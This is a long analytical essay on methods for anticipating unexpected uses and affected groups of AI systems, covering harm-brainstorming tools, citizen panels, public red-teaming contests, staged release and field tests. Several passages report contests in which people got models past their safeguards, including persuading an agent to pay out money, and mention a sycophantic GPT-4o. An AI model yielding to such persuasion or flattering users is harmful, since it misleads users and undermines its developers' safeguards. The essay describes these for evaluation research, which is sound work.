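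*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that starts from a short description of an AI system and a list of ways it can go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant. A language model suggests who might be affected, including people who never use the system, such as the applicant's family. The tool pairs every group with every error and writes an unfinished story for each pair. For a homework tutor, one story might ask the reader to imagine being a parent whose child's correct answer was marked wrong, and to complete the sentence "You may be harmed because". Paid crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 then complete the stories.

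The researchers tried this on hiring, lending, content moderation, medical diagnosis and the monitoring of employees' messages. GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers produced 4,113 completions, and the researchers judged only 7 percent of them not meaningful. In the message-monitoring case, the crowd and GPT-3 each named about 14 kinds of harm per affected group, and together they named 19. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI reviewed the results, and all of them found harms that made sense and that they thought they would have missed. One, for example, had forgotten about the stress on content moderators.

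AHA! is less suited to finding new uses. In pilot tests, some stories did not specify what an employer would do with the system's output, and both GPT-3 and the crowd workers responded by describing problematic uses. Buçinca and colleagues wanted consequences, so they fixed the use in advance. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the answers that an evaluator of a general-purpose model would most want. They also acknowledge that the tool covers harms from faulty behaviour, not from intended or malicious uses. If an AI tutor replies kindly and correctly to a lonely pupil, and the pupil gradually stops talking to adults, the grid has no obvious place for that harm because the tutor made no error.

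In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) looked for uses of facial recognition and analysis by giving GPT-4 the technology's name and 46 areas of life to consider. For each use, GPT-4 had to state the area, the purpose, the technical capability, who operates the system and who is subject to it. If a school takes attendance by scanning faces, the school is the operator and the students are the subjects. This format makes it hard to overlook people who never chose the technology. GPT-4 then marked unrealistic uses and sorted the list by the risk classes of the EU's AI Act.

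It produced 138 uses and marked eight as unlikely, including detecting plant diseases. In studies with 12 developers and 13 compliance experts, majorities considered the other 130 realistic. The compliance experts' majority view matched GPT-4's risk class in 94.5 percent of cases. But the experts had seen GPT-4's answer and its reasons before giving their own, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

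Herdel and colleagues also collected 75 uses of facial recognition from 97 research papers, and found all but three of them in GPT-4's list. They matched the two lists loosely, counting "detect fatigue in individuals" as found because GPT-4's list included tired drivers. GPT-4's training data probably described most of these uses. The result shows that GPT-4 can list known uses, which helps an assessor who doesn't know them, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 can foresee new ones.

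One of the three missing uses was smart glasses that display the names of the people in view, an idea researchers had described by 2011. In autumn 2024, a few months after the ExploreGen paper appeared, two Harvard students showed that they could identify strangers with camera glasses and a face-search website. A single miss is weak evidence about the method.

### Starting from past harms

Other tools collect examples of problems that technology has already caused. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024), in *BLIP*, gathered 42,405 articles on social media, voice assistants and virtual reality from four technology publications. Software narrowed these to 2,616 that discussed undesirable consequences. GPT-3.5 summarised each consequence and assigned it to an aspect of life, such as health or politics. Users can search and filter the summaries. In a check, 42 of 50 summaries were reliable, but only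 38 percent of the assignments to an aspect of life were correct.

In the main study, nine computer scientists listed undesirable consequences of technologies in their own field. They worked first from memory, then with a web search and finally with BLIP, which added an average of seven consequences to each list. Because BLIP always came last, the participants had already used up their obvious ideas, which makes the seven more impressive. But BLIP gave them a ready-made catalogue of thousands of entries, which was likely to contain something new to them. In a second study, each of six researchers found several consequences relevant to their own projects.

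*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) brings similar material to people while they are building with a language model. It starts from the prompt, the written instructions that a builder gives the model. The tool converts the prompt and more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then displays the reports closest to the prompt. A warning symbol becomes more prominent as the number of similar reports rises. A language model also suggests uses, the people each use might affect and how it might harm them. The builder can edit these suggestions in a branching diagram.

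The study involved 42 people at Google who build things with language models. Each listed harms unaided for an email summariser, then used one of three aids on another product, then listed harms unaided for an article summariser. Those who used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who used a simpler version listed 3.00 more. A written guide based on existing methods made almost no difference.

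Wang and colleagues had seven raters score how likely and how severe the harms were. The average scores did not change significantly, so the researchers concluded that quality held steady while quantity rose. But the raters barely agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could easily fail to show a change in quality.

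The change in how participants thought is more encouraging. At first, most asked how the product might fail. After using Farsight, more began by asking who would use the product and for what, and more considered people who would not use it at all. But when the tool suggested that students without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, some participants objected that a product cannot harm people by being absent from their lives.

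*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), the newest of these tools, is meant to choose past incidents more carefully. It uses 2,034 incidents from a public collection and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where makers announce new products. GPT-4o describes each product and incident by eight attributes, such as the type of technology, the field of application and the target users. The ranking model scores each incident by adding a weight for every attribute it shares with the product and another for similar wording, then returns the five highest-scoring incidents. A language model then writes a scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product.

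The weights affect which groups an assessor sees. A shared field of application adds 1.058 to an incident's score before a final rescaling, while shared target users add 0.650. If two incidents otherwise match the homework tutor equally well, one involving teachers and school software will rank above one involving teenagers and a companion app, although the second is the better warning about lonely pupils. Participants in the user study asked for vulnerable groups to count too, and Tang and colleagues added them as one of 13 new attributes, which ranked fifteenth of 21 by weight in the retrained model.

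GPT-4o rated RiskLens's recommendations above those of a simpler text search in 86.2 percent of 246 comparisons. The figure was 85.3 percent for 150 products added after the training data ended in October 2024. It was 91.4 percent with the new attributes and revised judging criteria. GPT-4o also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens's ranking model, so the model was in effect trained to match its judge's ratings. But when the researchers checked 50 comparisons themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o in 43.

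The 21 participants in the user study, mostly graduate students and researchers, rated their own plans for assessing risk higher on all 11 measures after using the tool. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the plan.

### Why past incidents favour known groups

A group can appear in these search results only if something has already happened to it, somebody has published an account, and the account describes something similar to the new product. These conditions favour people who already use an established technology and whose troubles interest journalists. Pang and colleagues found that 278 of about 14,300 articles on virtual reality passed their filters, compared with 1,498 of about 8,000 on social media. This may be because virtual reality is less harmful, but it also had far fewer users.

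Farsight's warning symbol has the same weakness. If nothing like a product has existed before, few incident reports will resemble its prompt, and the symbol will give little warning. Wang and colleagues illustrate their tool with an invented teacher building a program that comments on essays. The incidents she sees mostly involve students cheating, and she finds the use closest to her own among the language model's suggestions instead.

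Still, many harms repeat earlier ones. Anyone who searched past incidents before xAI released Grok's image editor could have found the undressing app DeepNude. A tool that reliably reminds developers of such cases would be useful even if it never identified a new group of affected people. It would have added little in Grok's case, though, because xAI already knew of this use.

### Stories about the future

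Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger ask people to write short fictional scenarios about a technology's effects. In one study, 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators wrote about generative AI in the news. In another, 106 Americans wrote about personal chatbots. The researchers then sorted the stories by the impacts they described and compared the writers. Ordinary people can take part without technical vocabulary, and they know things about their own lives that an expert may not. The researchers still choose the topic and interpret the results.

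A story has an advantage over a list of risks because it normally connects a person, a use and a consequence. A story about a boy who tells his homework tutor what he no longer tells his father is more specific than "loss of human agency", which could mean almost anything.

But adding detail to a story makes it less probable, even though it also makes it more convincing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that many pupils will confide in the tutor, a 20 percent chance that those who do will withdraw from their parents, and a 30 percent chance that their schoolwork will then suffer. The whole story has only a 3 percent chance of coming true (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3), but readers may find it more plausible than the first step alone.

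Judging imagined impacts by how plausible they sound is common but risky. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, for example, trained language models on harms reported in the news and assessed their output for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. A well-written account of something that never happens could score highly on all four.

### Experiments in a simulated future

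In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose replacing some of this imagining with experiments. Researchers would put present-day people into a simulation of a future technology, vary its features or the rules around it, and measure what the participants do. The simulation may be a written description, a mock app, virtual reality or a staged environment. In some studies, a hidden person plays the machine. Researchers have used this setup to test whether people would obey a robot boss.

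The best-known example from the same researchers concerns self-driving cars. They asked people whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash, and eventually collected over 40 million decisions online. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred a car that protected its passengers. A list of uses would probably not include this conflict between two roles.

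Rahwan and colleagues identify three ways such an experiment can mislead. Participants may not behave as real users will, the technology may turn out differently, and society may change in the meantime. About twenty years ago, for example, researchers surveyed people about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but nanotechnology then developed in other directions. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. For AI, they suggest studying narrower applications, such as medical triage.

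An unreleased frontier model easily meets the first condition, since it already works. The maker of the homework tutor could let teenagers use a prototype for several evenings, without telling them to stick to homework, and some might start talking about themselves. But the experimenters would have to let participants choose what to talk about. If they gave everyone ten algebra problems, they would learn only how teenagers do algebra with a tutor.

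According to the paper, experiments on cooperation between people and machines seemed speculative until chatbots and AI agents became common. The choice of subject proved timely. To find out whether the results were right, somebody would have to compare them with how people treat the agents they now use.

### Number of ideas and accuracy

No test of the five tools checked whether the groups or uses on the tool's list later appeared. ExploreGen's test compared the tool's list with older literature, and RiskLens's test on later products measured whether GPT-4o rated the recommended incidents as relevant, not whether anything similar then happened. The studies provide decent evidence that such tools help people list more possibilities, but almost none that the additional possibilities are the right ones.

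A method that foresees most of the important uses can also list far more unimportant ones. Suppose ten unexpected uses of a model become important. One method lists 1,000 uses, including nine of the ten, and another lists 20, including six. The longer list misses only one important use, but more than 99 percent of its entries are distractions. The shorter list misses four, but a developer could examine all of it before release. AHA! produced more than 800 completions per scenario, and several of the professionals who reviewed them worried that the hard part would be sorting through them.

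A long list of possible uses and affected groups is most useful when each entry can be checked quickly. If a developer can test 1,000 suggested misuses automatically overnight, false alarms waste little time. A trial with lonely teenagers takes weeks, so the developer can run only a few such trials and needs a method that ranks the most likely groups near the top.

### How to test the methods on a past release

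A dated test would put a method back at the time of an earlier release and compare its forecasts with what followed. It could work like this:

1. Choose a set of past releases by a fixed rule, such as every major chatbot model of 2024, so that famous failures don't dominate.
2. For each release, remove all articles and incident reports published after it. Use a language model whose training data also end before that date.
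3. Have each method produce the same number of forecasts, say 50. Each must name a group, a use and a consequence, and give the probability that it will appear within two years.
4. Ask people who haven't seen the forecasts to list what did appear, using usage statistics and surveys as well as incident databases.
5. Have coders label both lists in the same way and count the matches.

The forecasts need to be specific enough to be proven wrong. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool instructed to avoid statements such as "Creates bias in the system" and prefer ones such as "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". The second statement could be checked against records. However, the tool starts from a use someone has already chosen, so for this test it would also have to propose the use.

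For the fifth step, researchers could adapt the codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues used to compare companies' warnings with incidents. The codebook has the same labels for both, including who is harmed, the type of harm and the type of risk. Coders would also need to label what the AI is used for. Otherwise a forecast that teenagers would cheat with a chatbot might count as a match for a report of teenagers becoming dependent on one.

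Some forecasts will match later uses by luck, so the test needs comparisons, such as a list of what people did with the previous model, which takes no effort to produce, or a list of forecasts written for a different product. If forecasts for an image generator match the later uses of a homework tutor nearly as well as forecasts written for the tutor do, the method mostly produces generalities.

The second step is the hardest to get right. A language model trained in 2026 has learned about Grok's images and users' attachment to GPT-4o, and instructing it to answer as if it were 2023 will not remove that knowledge. An older model avoids this problem but is less capable, so the test might underestimate what the method could do with a current one.

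Researchers could start with RiskLens's data, which are already split at October 2024, with 346 incidents before the split and 1,688 added afterwards. They could rank the older incidents for each product that existed by then and see whether those products later had similar failures. They would have to check when each newer incident happened, since some may be old incidents documented late. Most products on Product Hunt are also too obscure for journalists to report their failures.

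Some published lists are already old enough to check without reconstructing anything. Crowd workers completed AHA!'s stories in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. ExploreGen's 2024 list labels 39 uses of facial recognition as upcoming, and someone could now count how many have come into use.

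## Bringing outside groups into the assessment

Even with tools for imagining uses, a developer's staff have to guess what other people will want. They could instead ask those people while the design can still change. Practitioners of technology assessment have tried this since the 1980s, particularly in Denmark and the Netherlands, and some AI developers now do something similar.

### Taking part in the design

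Traditional technology assessment took a technology as given. In constructive technology assessment, developers meet outsiders during design and change the product in response. Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, described this as a shift from assessing impacts to broadening the design process.

According to *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002), practitioners of this method map the interested parties and recent technical developments, try the technology out early under controlled conditions to catch unexpected effects, and arrange a dialogue between innovators and the public. Whatever they learn about social effects becomes an additional requirement for the design.

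Schot's *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (2001) divides participants into people who develop a technology, people who experience its effects, people who regulate it, and a fourth party that brings the others together. For an AI homework tutor, the fourth party might be a consumer organisation that arranges for the company's engineers to meet with pupils, parents and school counsellors.

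The engineers have to attend. In 1995, residents of the Dutch city of Groningen held four workshops on traffic congestion and came up with several feasible schemes. The people who designed the city's traffic systems were not there, which Schot thought defeated the purpose.

A Dutch government programme on sustainable technology had more success. Representatives of companies, universities, supermarkets, consumers and environmental organisations met three times to discuss protein foods that could replace meat. The meetings showed that developers had neglected taste and texture, which helped redirect their research. Several companies and universities also started new research programmes. However, a food company could have learned from an ordinary tasting that people care about taste. The participants never discussed what people value in food, and the later research went ahead without this kind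 of assessment. Most other parts of the programme did not involve users or citizens, partly because managers were under pressure to find options that would attract business funding.

Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work alongside laboratory researchers from the start. In real-time technology assessment, as they called it, the social scientists study how people responded to comparable technologies in the past, map who is researching what, and follow public attitudes through surveys and media coverage. They then bring researchers and the public together, ideally in these steps:

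1. The assessors and a laboratory write a scenario of the technology's likely effects.
2. Laboratory researchers and lay people discuss it and work out alternative scenarios.
3. The researchers talk the alternatives over with colleagues and may change their research questions, planned applications or intended customers.
4. The lay participants learn about the research and what it might be used for.
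5. Both groups record what they did, for example in diaries or interviews.
6. The assessors check whether events followed one of the alternatives instead of the original scenario.

The main example was nanotechnology, which deals with materials at the scale of atoms. One idea was to release tiny crystals into the air to capture pollution. Lay people might ask what happens when someone breathes the crystals in, and a laboratory can respond to that question more easily before a company has built a business on them.

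The assessors can use the original scenario as a baseline to look for evidence that the discussions made a difference. Without a comparison group, this is a weak test, because a laboratory may change course for many other reasons. Guston and Sarewitz were also only proposing the method, and had just preliminary experience with researchers at two universities, who were receptive.

### The Danish citizen panels

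The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed the consensus conference format. It held more than 20 such conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference* (2020).

The Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* describes the usual procedure. The Board advertised in newspapers or wrote to about 2,000 randomly chosen people, and 100 to 200 typically replied. It chose a panel of about 15 of them who roughly reflected the Danish population and had no special knowledge of the subject. The panel spent two weekends reading and drafting questions. Experts answered the questions at a four-day public forum in the parliament building, where the panel cross-examined them and then wrote a report. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not comment on its conclusions.

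A 1992 panel on genetically engineered animals distinguished between uses of the technology instead of giving a single verdict on it. The panel worried that patents on animals would encourage people to treat them purely as objects, and perhaps eventually to treat other people that way. It feared that altered animals released into the wild might outcompete wild species, but saw no appreciable ecological danger in engineered cows in a fenced field. It also supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity.

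Some panels had practical effects. After conferences in the late 1980s, parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance and left genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme. In the early 1990s, the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research strategy after a panel condemned designing animals to withstand industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. The Wilson Center wants the United States to adopt such methods, so it probably chose favourable examples, although they include specific laws.

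Panels can also expose experts' assumptions. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a 2003 panel where economists had to justify the use of environmental economics in policy to lay people. Blok suggests that their defence was not fully successful because they failed to reflect on their own values. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a similar panel on chatbots might have asked why the company treated a user's thumbs-up as a sign of good advice.

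The citizens in Blok's account chose their experts from a planning committee's list. They could question the experts freely, but they depended on the committee to suggest people who disagreed with one another.

### Impact assessments and public red teaming

Public bodies that use AI can consult the people it will affect through a stakeholder impact assessment. Leslie (2019) explains how to do one in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector. The project team identifies whom the system will affect and which of them are most vulnerable. It makes a first assessment while defining the problem, returns to it before the system goes live, and repeats it during use, consulting the public along the way. Leslie wants the effort to match the stakes, so a spam filter would need less scrutiny than a system that detects cancer.

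This approach suits a public body with a particular purpose. An office that wants to rank housing applications knows who applies and can invite some of them, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such list of users. The guide consists of instructions, so it is not evidence that these assessments lead teams to change their systems.

Public red teaming is the form of participation AI developers have used most. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from several leading developers misbehave. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs similar contests, reports roughly 2,500 participants.

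Later contests have been larger, but more people do not necessarily try a wider range of things. In Stormrae's own contest, 14,959 people sent 64,526 messages to one AI agent that controlled a pot of money, and five of them got it to pay out. This was a demanding test of whether the agent resisted persuasion, but all the participants had the same goal.

Other organisers have tried to cover more languages. The GSMA, an association of mobile operators, and Zindi, a website for data scientists, ran a contest in eight African languages in spring 2026. Tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) reports that 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, about a tenth of which passed validation. A third of the accepted tests were in Swahili and about a fifth in Hausa. Nearly 8 percent concerned unsafe medical advice, where a bad answer in an untested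 language could hurt someone with no bad intentions. According to *GSMA and Zindi Launch AI Safety Challenge Targeting Africa's Linguistic Diversity*, the organisers also asked for conversations that mix languages, as many Africans do in everyday speech.

The organisers published the tests but no failure rates for particular models, so it is unclear which weaknesses the developers already knew about or whether they fixed any. The contest offered $5,000 in prizes and recruited data scientists, so it widened the range of languages more than the range of occupations. A data scientist in Kano can write a convincing request in Hausa but may know little more than a colleague in California about what a Hausa-speaking farmer would ask.

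At a March 2026 event in Barcelona, about 130 people tested models from telecommunications companies such as SK Telecom and AT&T, and 78 submitted results. The organisers concealed which company made each model and gave the findings to the companies privately, according to ZDNet Korea's *130명 몰렸다"…MWC26 달군 '글로벌 AI 레드팀 챌린지' 흥행 성공* (2026). Reporting findings privately probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone acted on them.

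Larger prizes can attract more skilled attackers. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for tactics that get past the safeguards of leading developers' models, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. But these contests reward people for making a model break its rules. They would not reward a teenager for spending an hour telling an AI homework tutor about her family, although the company might learn more from that conversation than from another successful attack.

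### Public input into the rules for a model

OpenAI has also asked members of the public how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom were in the United States. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking.

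A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and some by a language model. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest as unworkable or contrary to its principles.

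Both the participants' rankings and their explanations were useful. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

Schot complains that car manufacturers' consumer research invites drivers to try a new car and asks them about comfort, speed and acceleration, so drivers seem to want only more of these. The same complaint applies to OpenAI's exercise, because staff chose the requests beforehand and participants had little opportunity to raise their own uses. The exercise could improve how a model answers a lonely teenager, but it was not designed to find out how many such teenagers there are or what else they want from the model.

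### Objections to participation

Guston and Sarewitz acknowledge that the groups an assessment would invite may not exist yet, because public concern usually develops after a technology reaches the market. They suggest starting with projects that resemble existing controversies, because some people already have views on those. Where no organised groups exist, they would advertise for participants and perhaps pay them, as researchers do in clinical trials.

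Another reply is that a group's future members usually exist before the group forms. Before an AI tutor is released, for example, lonely teenagers who might later confide in it can already describe what they look for late at night, and school counsellors can too. Consulting such people helps less with uses that nobody suspects, because the organisers would not know whom to invite. Schot therefore wants developers to keep anticipating effects after a technology is in use, and to keep the design flexible enough to change.

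Organised groups are also easier to invite than unorganised ones. In the Dutch talks on protein foods, organisations spoke on behalf of consumers, but a consumer organisation may not share the concerns of someone who has never heard of it. The Danish panels avoided this by choosing individuals, but the panels were small and all their members had volunteered. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, the probability that a random panel of 15 includes at least one member is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26 percent. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 members. Organisers can seldom let 1,000 people question experts for four days, but they can deliberately invite a small group they already know about.

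Assessors can also learn from people who don't belong to an organised group by reading what they write. In the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, Bengio and colleagues cite a study of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. This approach doesn't require inviting users or choosing someone to represent them, but people who post on Reddit are not typical of all users.

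Organised groups still have a role. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament and concluded that participation is more likely to be effective where it is connected to a strong and articulate civil society. A trade union or patients' association can keep pressing the case of a panel's fifteen citizens after they go home from the press conference.

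Malicious users will not take part, or at least will not explain their plans. Other people can imitate them, and prizes give those people a reason to try hard. In a 2025 competition that Bengio and colleagues mention, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 models. Researchers can also run "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task, such as planning an attack, with and without a model's help.

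These methods work best when the organisers know what an attacker wants. If they do not, they can ask people who deal with offenders. Someone who investigates fake plays for a streaming service could have told the maker of a music generator why a fraudster would want thousands of mediocre songs.

The most discouraging objection is that outside groups may take part and change nothing. In 1996 the Dutch government set aside a year for public debate on whether Rotterdam needed a new harbour area. Many senior officials and industry representatives stayed out of the open discussions and saved their comments for afterwards. Of the participants surveyed, 71 percent said citizens had little influence on the outcome, and the government decided to build the harbour.

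Schot points out that the decision also included further studies of the consequences and of ways to move some polluting activities elsewhere. He believes this would never have happened without the debate. The participants may still have been right about their influence on the main question. People who join a debate about whether to build something are likely to be disappointed if they can affect only how it is built, so organisers should say at the start which decisions are still open.

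The Danish panels had an advantage in reporting to a parliament, which could pass a law even if companies objected. Even so, the government dissolved the Board in 2011, and its successor is a private foundation. AI developers that consult the public usually decide for themselves what to do with the answers. They could promise in advance to publish a response to every main finding, with reasons for any they reject. OpenAI partly did this when it published its participants' answers and explained why it had not adopted some of their proposals.

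### People who do not use AI

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people, or roughly four fifths of the world's population, do not use generative AI. They also give a figure of 3.7 billion for people who do not use the internet. If nobody in that second group uses generative AI, about 3.1 billion people use the internet but not generative AI.

Not all of the 6.8 billion are affected non-users. Some, such as a baby in a village without electricity, may hardly feel AI's effects yet. But a person who uses ChatGPT every day is an affected non-user of the software that rejects her job application. The estimate therefore roughly indicates how many people a developer would miss by consulting only AI users, but not how many any particular system will harm.

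Better figures are available for some harms. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Many of these children may never have used an image generator.

Non-users can also lose options because other people adopt a technology. The Wilson Center gives the example of a person who would like to cycle to work but is afraid of being hit by a car. Similarly, an applicant who writes every letter herself may have to compete with people who send hundreds of AI-generated ones. She might start using AI only because others do, and a developer looking at usage figures would then mistake her use for satisfaction.

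In principle, constructive technology assessment includes social actors, whom Schot defines in his encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* as those who experience a technology's effects, or draw attention to them, without being directly engaged in developing it. They are easiest to find when a system has a definite purpose. For example, an employer that plans to screen applications with AI has the addresses of people it rejected in earlier years and could ask some of them to review the plan.

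The maker of a general-purpose model has no such addresses, and its usual ways of recruiting people favour those who are already online. OpenAI's participants varied in how much they used AI, but all could read English. Postal invitations, like those the Danish Board sent, could reach people who have never used a chatbot. People who cannot read would need to be interviewed in person. Reaching these groups costs more than an online survey, but non-users may ask for things that customers rarely think of, such as a way to appeal against an automated decision or to get a fake picture taken down.

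## Limited release, field tests and monitoring of use

Consultation works best when the organisers know whom to invite. A developer can learn about groups that nobody has thought of by letting a limited number of people use a model, watching what they do with it and correcting problems before more people use it. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that one can still correct. Developers already release some models in stages and monitor how people use them, and researchers have begun to run field tests, in which people try a system in realistic settings.

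### GPT-2 and staged release

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four versions over nine months, from the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), to the largest, with 1.5 billion. Anyone could download a version once it was out, and four partner organisations studied the models' risks in the meantime.

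OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse. Most of those people seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought news coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

Tests by OpenAI's partners were more worrying. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and it then produced text that matched the ideology. In a Cornell University study, readers found hand-picked fake news stories from the second-smallest version credible about 66 percent of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was around 75 percent, close to that for real *New York Times* articles. Propagandists could therefore have used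 GPT-2, but OpenAI had found hardly any sign that they did, and gave this as one reason for releasing the largest version.

It was a weak reason, because OpenAI could not see what people did with a model they had downloaded. It could see only what they wrote in public, and Solaiman and colleagues admitted that state-backed groups are hard to observe. They also wrote that real cases of misuse would affect the timing of later releases, but did not say how many cases or how serious. Other people also limited OpenAI's control. A student in Munich reproduced the model and decided not to publish it, while a group at Brown University published a similar one.

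OpenAI saw much more of how people used its models from June 2020, when it began offering GPT-3 as a hosted service, at first to a small group. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected.

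OpenAI also corrected one of its safeguards after observing how people used GPT-3. It had limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits made little difference to how often people broke the rules. GPT-3 was more capable than GPT-2 and so probably attracted more misuse, but OpenAI could hardly have learned any of this by reading forums.

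Developers now mostly stage access by group, not by model size as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Vetted organisations get a powerful model first, as with Claude Mythos Preview, and the public later gets a version with more safeguards. Developers choose the first groups with a particular danger in mind. A bank's use of a model to find flaws in its own software will reveal very little about how teenagers would use the model.

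*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, to reveal a wider range of uses. Outside auditors would also worry less about losing access for publishing unflattering results. But the board would still have to think of groups to include. A lottery among ordinary users would avoid this, at least for groups that already use the developer's products.

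### Field tests

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that benchmarks cannot measure the longer-term effects of AI, such as changes in how people behave. They want field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks. Researchers would randomly assign participants to conditions, record what they do and what the system answers, and follow the usual rules for protecting human subjects. A developer could run such a test before release. The paper proposes a programme of these tests but reports no results.

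Two of the same researchers have since proposed a permanent facility, which is also still only a design. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), at Virginia State University. Large panels of participants would carry out realistic tasks remotely, and FRAME would log whether they used the AI, overrode its advice or went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe their own sessions. A scripted program would attempt the same tasks, so that researchers could compare its results with the participants'.

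FRAME's funding may limit what it discovers. Organisations would have no say over methods or publication, but they would pay for trials of the uses they care about and help choose the questions. A school publisher might pay to learn whether an AI homework tutor saves teachers time, but it has less reason to ask whether pupils use it for company. Schwartz and Waters also accept that researchers cannot ethically study severe emotional dependence directly. They would use safer tasks that involve similar mechanisms, but researchers cannot easily check that such a task resembles the real problem until real cases exist.

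The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a small field test as part of a pilot called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's dietary needs, or help plan a trip.

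NIST tested the applications in three ways. It sent them a few scripted prompts, including a request for hamburger recipes that took account of a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to make them fail, for instance by getting the travel planner to describe a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers used them normally, for as long as they liked, then filled in a questionnaire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the red teaming, which was open to any adult living in the United States.

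Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, analysed three of the applications, using feedback from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers as well as the judgements of professional annotators. They scored each application from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk of invalid or unreliable answers. Each application used a different model for a different task, so the scores can be compared across test methods but not across applications.

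| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television guide looked better with scripted prompts than in ordinary use, while the meal planner looked much worse. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the people who planned meals may have missed errors, that the model may have handled single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real requests. The first explanation has some support, because field testers rated the meal planner more favourably (2.03) than did the annotators who read the field-test conversations (3.56). But the testers rated the television guide less favourably than the annotators did. With so few testers and only eight scripted prompts about meals, chance could account for much of these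 differences.

Przybocki, a NIST official, hoped that human testers would reveal effects "not known ahead of time", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The pilot gave them little opportunity because NIST assigned each tester a task, and someone asked to plan a meal is unlikely to bring up a personal problem such as a divorce. Testers did get a free session before each task, but the instructions asked them to use it to learn about a topic.

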